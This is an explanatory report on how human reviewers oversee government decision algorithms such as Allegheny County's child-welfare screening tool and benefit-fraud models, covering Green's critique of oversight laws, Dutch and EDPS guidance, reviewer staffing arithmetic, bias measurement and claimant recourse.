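Whether that counts as protection depends on what the decision does. If the additional white children were in danger, the earlier system had neglected them, and opening a case may have helped them. If a benefits office reduced its disparity by wrongly flagging more people from the majority, nobody would be better off. A smaller gap is good evidence of more equal treatment, but it can't show that a system makes fewer mistakes.

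In the version of their study that a journal accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and her colleagues analyse false positives and false negatives, and conclude that the tool probably reduced disparities while improving welfare for both Black and white children. This answers part of Stapleton's objection. But nobody has an independent record of which children were at risk. The available data mostly record what the agency and the courts did later, and those decisions may also be biased. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool, so confirmation by people who didn't would be useful.

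The other studies have limits too. Letting the score decide every case is a hypothetical policy, and the 20-point gap depends on where the researchers set the cut-off for an investigation. The 2019 evaluation found no sign that the tool had made screening more consistent, but that comparison included only the 11 screeners who had handled enough reports both before and after the tool was introduced. All the evidence comes from one county, which has let several teams of researchers examine its data. Agencies that are less open may have less careful reviewers. Families can't check any of this because the county doesn't let them or their lawyers see the scores.

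### What the Allegheny screeners had

The table compares the working conditions in the two large experiments on biased recommendations with those in Allegheny County.

| | European professionals | American participants | Allegheny screeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information the software didn't use | None | None about the candidates | The details of the report, and the context of old records |
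| Could a reviewer recognise a mistake? | Hardly, since performance was difficult to guess | No, the candidates were equally good | Often, if the score didn't fit the file |
| Experience of this kind of decision | Professionals with an unfamiliar task | Little in most cases | Part of their daily work |
| Effect of disagreeing | Lower earnings, on average | None | A supervisor had to approve some overrides |

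Independent information probably matters most. The European professionals had experience, authority and an explicit warning that the model might discriminate, but none of this led them to correct it. They had no facts they could use to judge when it was wrong. The Allegheny screeners had such facts and used them, even when an override meant asking a supervisor. The British caseworkers who check requests for benefit advances are in a similar position. They see the claimant's evidence and refuse only some of the flagged requests.

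Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues summarise in their paper on humanwashing. People and AI together performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination outperformed both, however, when the people were better at the task than the AI. Reviewers are more likely to be better at it if they have relevant information that the software lacks. The finding also implies that reviewers may add less as models become more accurate overall, even if a model still makes many mistakes about one group.

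An explanation of the software's reasoning does not seem to replace independent information. The European professionals saw a separate grade for each characteristic, including the generic model's low grades for being a woman or Italian. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. A reviewer can learn from an explanation why the software flagged a claimant for undeclared income, but she still needs the bank statement to know whether the claimant had any.

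Job experience also appears to help, but the evidence is more limited. Senior screeners in Allegheny County relied less on the score, whereas hiring experience made no clear difference in the American experiment. The two results are compatible if experience helps mainly when the case contains something an experienced person would notice.

The incentives differed as well. A European professional who rejected the discriminatory advice could expect to earn less, and the companies that review Medicare requests can likewise earn more when they refuse them. The researchers did not vary the payment, so they can't say how much it contributed. It probably had some effect, given what the participants later said about putting their employers first.

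These comparisons are between studies that used different people and tasks. Nobody has given half of one group of officials independent evidence and the other half only the software's data, then measured how many wrongful flags each half caught among majority and minority claimants. The results fit the explanation that reviewers' access to information matters, but such an experiment might show that time, training or professional duty explains more of the difference.

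None of the experiments gave reviewers the software's error rates for each group. Reviewers in Europe received only a general warning that the model might lead people to discriminate, and it had no effect. A reviewer who knew that flags on minority claimants were right much less often than other flags would have a more specific reason to look again, but she might also become suspicious of the wrong cases or stop trusting the software altogether. Even the Allegheny screeners, who had most of the advantages the laboratory participants lacked, closed only a little over half of the gap the tool alone would have left.

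## Making human review work in a deployed system

The screeners in Allegheny County corrected part of their tool's bias, but most human oversight policies don't require an agency to check that its reviewers can do the same. Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on risk scores with Yiling Chen, argues that governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main protection against faulty algorithms.

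### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rest on the assumption that a person will notice when the software is wrong, but none requires an agency to test this assumption before using the software.

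Green next argues that the evidence contradicts the assumption. An agency can get around a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining a system's reasoning can make people trust its wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

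Green concludes that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

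The policies also shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had been punished. The chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers put such a system into use, Green considers them more responsible than the officers.

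Green states the premise about evidence too strongly. He cites the finding that Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores, but treats it as an exception. The experiments in the previous section suggest that reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks, and many of the studies Green relies on gave people no such information. The conclusion about legitimacy still holds, because an agency that has never tested its reviewers can't know whether they protect anyone.

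### Proof before use

Green would make the agency justify the system in writing before using it. He would rule out some uses altogether, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy software | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
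| More trustworthy software | Mainly or only software decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

In the top left and bottom right cells, people may use the software only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. Software could be suited to predicting whether a claimant has undeclared income, but deciding whether to stop her rent money requires more discretion, because the official also has to consider what will happen to her.

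The agency would then test the people and the software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and later with practitioners. It would also plan how to monitor overrides after launch. Finally, it would publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting.

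One objection is that the proposal puts the burden of proof on software but not on the officials it would replace or advise. Racial disparities in Allegheny County were larger before the county adopted its tool, and Telangana's officials had sometimes taken bribes. Green replies that an agency can reform its work without an algorithm. That is true, but the proposal does not require such reform, so a biased manual process could continue because nobody proposed to automate it.

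Laboratory tests may also give misleading results, because the civil servants taking part have no backlog and know that researchers are watching. A trial in the office would be more informative. The software could score real claims for three months without affecting any payment, while reviewers handled those claims under their usual workload.

Democratic approval has a different weakness, since the people a fraud model wrongly flags are usually a minority and often an unpopular one. Political pressure helped make the Dutch benefits office so strict. But Amsterdam's council stopped a welfare model after the people it affected objected. Green acknowledges that meaningful public participation is still an unsolved problem. An approval process would probably protect claimants better if it gave their representatives the test results and required the council to answer their objections.

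### What a reviewer needs

Two European data protection bodies offer practical advice on meaningful human review. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, lists preventing unintended exclusion and discrimination among its aims. The authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is mostly questions for agencies to ask themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, addresses similar topics in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

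Both discuss a Polish system that shows how an agency can formally give staff authority but keep them from using it. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category. But according to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves". Some local managers discouraged or banned changes. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advisers rarely went against the algorithm.

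An agency needs to record overrides, so it should tell reviewers what the records are for. It could promise in writing that a reasonable override will never count against a reviewer, even if it proves wrong, and deal with careless work separately. The EDPS recommends that investigations of serious failures examine the design, the procedures and the number of alerts, not just the person who missed an alert.

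Reviewers also need facts from outside the system. The Dutch draft gives the example of an empty address field, which software might treat as suspicious even when the address is kept secret to protect the person. A reviewer who can ask about it will learn, for instance, that the claimant is hiding from a violent former husband. But requests for documents burden claimants, especially those who are ill or read poorly, so reviewers should first check what the agency already holds or can get from an employer or another office.

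Few people understand both benefits law and statistics. The draft suggests a team in which the officials who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. In the benefits office from the first section, the official could tell the supervisor that several recent flags involved secret addresses, and the supervisor could find out how many more there were.

EDPS recommends training reviewers with real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias. It also advises telling them which kind of error does more harm. The Dutch draft adds that they should be told how often the algorithm is wrong and which groups it may flag more often. The trainer should explain, with figures, that a group with many flags may simply have many false ones, so that reviewers don't become suspicious of the wrong people.

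Staff incentives can undermine human review. If managers reward staff for closing files or saving money, a reviewer who spends half an hour clearing an honest claimant will look unproductive. The agency could instead judge reviewers on a sample of their decisions, counting a wrongly stopped payment as at least as serious as a missed case of fraud.

### Ten thousand flags and six reviewers

Both bodies say that reviewers need enough time, but neither specifies how many minutes, since complex decisions take longer than simple ones. The Dutch draft recommends timing real reviewers before launch, so that the agency can calculate how many it needs.

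If software flags 10,000 claims a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes in the test, the reviews will take about 3,333 hours a month. If a full-time reviewer has 140 hours a month for casework after leave, meetings and training, the agency needs about 24 reviewers.

If the agency has six reviewers, they have 840 hours between them, about a quarter of what the work requires, so it has to choose what to give up.

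| What the agency does | What happens each month |
| --- | --- |
| Divides the time equally | Each flag gets about five minutes |
| Keeps to 20 minutes and lets the rest wait | Six people review 2,520 flags, and the backlog grows by 7,480 |
| Lets the software decide the rest | 7,480 people get a decision that no human has reviewed |
| Flags only what six people can review | 2,520 people face a check, and the other 7,480 claims go ahead |

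A reviewer with five minutes for each flag can read the flag and perhaps one document, but she can't phone the claimant or wait for a payslip. The agency could still truthfully say that a human reviews every flag. Most reviewers with so little time will have to rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and the EDPS recommends that agencies treat a system as automated if reviewers do this.

A backlog can do even more damage if payments stop while people wait. The 7,480 claims left over from the first month would take the six reviewers about three months to clear, even if no new flags arrived. After a year, nearly 90,000 people would be waiting.

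The last option is usually the best for an agency that can't hire. Some fraud will go undetected, but if the scores are reasonably accurate, the agency will drop the flags least likely to be right. The agency still has to check who is among the 2,520, because a model that is inaccurate for foreigners or people over 55 may give them its highest scores.

This option isn't available when everyone needs a decision, as with home care funding in Australia. An agency then has to hire more people, simplify the decision or admit that the software makes it. Admitting this at least lets claimants use whatever rights they have after an automated decision.

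### Reasons for agreeing, and a judgment before the score

Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an outcome, whereas Telangana's officials had to give reasons only for rejecting one.

The official's written reason should name the evidence for the decision. An official who stops a payment might write that the March bank statement shows a second salary, and one who lets it continue might write that the money was a gift from the claimant's sister. A menu with the option "flag appears correct" would make agreeing with the flag the easier choice again. An auditor can pull 50 files a month and check whether the document cited in each reason exists and supports the decision. Writing the reason takes time, so the test that produced the 20-minute figure should include it.

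The agency can also ask for a judgment before the reviewer sees the score. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and Green counts it among the few measures that have improved people's use of algorithms in experiments. EDPS describes a similar practice in radiology, where some doctors read the scan before they see the software's result. In a benefits office it could work like this:

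1. The reviewer reads the claim without the score and records a provisional decision with a reason.
2. The screen shows the score and the data that raised it.
3. She confirms or changes her decision, and gives a reason for any change.

The British and Dutch benefits offices hid the score from reviewers altogether. Showing it to reviewers after their review gives them a chance to notice and correct errors in the data, such as a wrong bank account or a car that belongs to somebody else.

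Recording both decisions also lets the agency measure how much the score influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers provisionally clear 150 majority and 150 minority claimants, then reverse 15 of the majority decisions and 45 of the minority decisions after seeing the score. The reversal rate is three times as high for minority claimants. Reviewers may be showing selective adherence, or the score may contain better evidence in those cases. Someone who doesn't know the score or the first decision can review the 60 files to find out which.

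One weakness is that the reviewer knows the software flagged every claim in her queue. The agency can mix in randomly chosen claims, as DWP does with low-risk requests for advances and as the Dutch draft suggests.

### Checking the reviewers and the software together

An agency will probably begin by counting how often reviewers override the system, because this takes little effort, but the count is easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. The officers may have deferred to the system, or it may usually have been right.

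Reviewers can override flags at the same rate in two groups and still protect one group less. In the first section's example, 65% of the flags on majority claimants were wrong, compared with 86% of the flags on minority claimants. If reviewers override 30% of flags in each group, and every override is correct, they clear 46% of the wrongly flagged majority claimants (30 ÷ 65) but only 35% of the wrongly flagged minority claimants (30 ÷ 86).

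An agency can use a second review to estimate how many flags were wrong in each group. The EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who checks the first reviewer's decision and one who decides independently without seeing it. Independent review is better for measuring errors, because people tend to stay close to a decision they have already read. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior official can obtain more evidence. The reviewers may still share a prejudice or a mistaken reading of the law, so the agency should also compare their decisions with appeal results.

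An agency can't calculate how often its system flags honest people from flagged claims alone, because it also needs to know how many honest people weren't flagged. Random audits of unflagged claims let it estimate that number. They can also find people who receive too little, which a fraud model isn't designed to detect. Auditors should use existing records where they can, and the agency should keep paying claimants during the audit, since they have given no cause for suspicion.

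Planted test cases show whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports test X-ray screeners by projecting images of weapons into scans of real luggage, then immediately telling the screeners whether they caught them. The Dutch draft proposes a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which the agency deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or results. For example, a benefits office could plant an invented claim that has been wrongly flagged and include a bank statement that disproves the flag.

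Planted cases can also test the reviewers for bias. The agency could prepare two versions of each claim that differ only in the claimant's name and send them to different reviewers. If reviewers clear 80% of 200 false flags under majority names and 60% of 200 under minority names, the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points. Agencies rarely have such a direct measure of how many errors their reviewers catch in each group.

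Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, even though they can't tell which cases are planted. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm. The agency using the algorithm could reduce this risk by reporting results by team and using individual results only for training.

Second reviews of 500 flags, audits of 500 unflagged claims and 100 planted cases would take about 367 hours a month at 20 minutes each, which would require between two and three more full-time reviewers. An agency with six reviewers could set aside a tenth of their time, enough for about 250 of these checks a month. But as EDPS points out, checks on a sample usually find an error only after it has taken effect, so they can't replace review of individual decisions.

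### Measuring bias without knowing people's ethnicity

Many agencies don't know a claimant's ethnicity or religion, and have good reasons not to record either. They can still compare results by age, sex, income, household type and whether earnings vary. These comparisons would have exposed the main faults of Robodebt and the British advances model.

The agency could ask a random sample of claimants to state their ethnicity in a confidential survey. A separate body, such as the national statistics office, could link the answers to the decisions and return only totals. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, as DWP found with its own questions. The researchers could reduce this problem by paying people to take part and offering interviews in several languages, and they could check whether those who refused had received more flags.

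A rougher method uses neighbourhood data. In the invented example below, the software wrongly flags 9% of honest minority claimants and 3% of honest majority claimants, but the agency knows only the ethnic make-up of each district.

| | Minority share of honest claimants | Honest claimants wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| District A | 60% | 6.6% |
| District B | 10% | 3.6% |

The true gap between the groups is 6 percentage points, but the districts differ by only 3, because both groups live in both districts. The agency can recover the true figure by dividing the gap between the districts by the difference in their minority shares (3 ÷ 0.5 = 6). This works only if people from the same group are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either district. If the software also wrongly flags people in district A more often regardless of group, for instance because rents there are unusual,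 the agency will wrongly attribute that effect to ethnicity.

Paired test cases avoid the problem because the agency invents the claimants and knows everything about them. It can feed the software pairs of otherwise similar claimants who differ in name, birthplace or postcode. But such a test covers only the differences that someone thought to include, so it can miss a combination of fields that acts as a proxy for ethnicity in real files. An agency should preferably use more than one of these methods and investigate any large gap that appears in two of them.

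### Deciding in advance when to suspend the system

DWP kept its advances model running despite the age disparity it had found. An agency can make such a decision depend less on judgment in the moment by setting limits before launch. For example, it might suspend the model if second reviews show that more than 15% of payment stops in any group were wrong, or if honest people in one group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in another. The right limits depend on how much harm a wrong decision does and how quickly the agency can reverse it.

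Small samples can trigger such a rule by chance. If the true error rate is 10% and auditors check 50 cases from a group, about one audit in eight will find an error rate above 15%. After the first bad result, the agency could immediately audit several hundred more cases and suspend the model if the result holds. For a very serious fault, such as software that stops payments to everyone who shares a surname with someone who has died, the agency should suspend the model without waiting for a larger sample.

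The person who can suspend the system shouldn't be the manager who has promised savings from it. EDPS describes a proposal called institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers may also be biased or have their own interests. Auditors would serve limited terms or rotate, more than one person would make important decisions, and the organisation would publish the results of tests of its human oversight. Publication would be especially useful here, because claimants' lawyers could see whether the agency had kept using the system after exceeding its own limit.

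Suspension also requires a fallback. If the office has dismissed everyone who could process claims by hand, switching off the model could leave people without money. For a fraud model, the easiest fallback is to pay claims and check a random sample. A system that calculates everyone's entitlement needs a fallback that staff have practised, either an older version of the system or a simple provisional payment.

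### Recourse for people who can't fight for it

As Green notes, many people have neither the knowledge nor the means to request a human review after a decision, and remedies can be slow. Recourse therefore has to require as little effort as possible from vulnerable people.

Effective human review begins with a notice that explains what happened. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the Dutch authority wants explanations to let people check whether their data are correct and lawful, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. The authority distinguishes general explanations of the process from specific ones, and a claimant needs the specific kind most. She can't answer "our system identified a discrepancy", but if she is told "we think you received €400 from a café in March", she can reply that she left the café in January. The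 notice should also state which document would settle the matter, who will decide and by when.

The agency usually knows, or can ask at the first contact, which language a claimant reads and whether she needs large print, a sign language interpreter or a telephone call. It should use that information for every notice, including automatic ones. A deadline should start when she receives a version she can use. She should be able to object by telephone or in person, or have a relative or an advice worker do it for her, without creating an online account. Someone who doesn't answer may be in hospital or afraid to open the envelope, so silence is poor evidence of fraud. An official could call or visit the claimant before stopping a payment.

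Who bears the cost of a delay in review depends on whether payments continue. In their paper on humanwashing, Wilson and colleagues ask whether a machine acts unless someone halts it or only after a person tells it to. For a benefit already being paid, the safer rule is that payments continue until a person decides to stop them. Suppose 10,000 claimants who each receive €300 a month are flagged, a quarter of the flags are correct, and review takes one month. Stopping payments during the review would withhold €2.25 million from 7,500 people entitled to it, while continuing them would pay €750,000 to 2,500 people who are not entitled to it.

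| During the review | Money withheld from entitled people | Money paid to people not entitled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments stop | €2.25 million | None |
| Payments continue | None | €750,000 |

The agency can recover some of the €750,000, but an entitled claimant who loses her flat in the meantime can't easily get it back. Continued payments also give the agency a reason to hire more reviewers or flag fewer people, because if it has six reviewers instead of 24, every extra month of delay costs it money.

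Two exceptions seem reasonable. The agency may need to stop a payment at once if there is good evidence that a thief has taken over the account, and it should then pay the real claimant another way. New claimants have no existing payment to continue, but the agency can give them a small advance. The agency should also limit repayment so that a claimant who reported her circumstances truthfully doesn't owe several months of benefit because the review was slow.

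The last step, missing from Robodebt's appeals, is to correct similar cases without waiting for complaints. When a reviewer or tribunal finds an error, the agency should identify the cause and search for every other decision it affected. If software matched one widow to a stranger's car because of a common name, the search would cover everyone it had matched on name alone. Staff would restore those payments, send the arrears and tell people what had happened. The agency can do this only if the system records the data, software version and reason behind each decision.

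An agency may be reluctant to look for its own mistakes, particularly when the arrears are large, so someone outside it needs the power to start the search. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) recommends that equality bodies, the public institutions that help people who face discrimination, use their powers to handle complaints, conduct inquiries and go to court. It also advises them to use the AI Act's registration and logging duties to find out where systems are in use, and to interpret the Act's definition of AI regardless of the technique used. That interpretation would make it harder for an agency to keep a system out of reach by calling it ordinary automation. An equality body that receives three complaints about the same kind of flag could then ask for the records of everyone flagged that way, including people who never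 complained.
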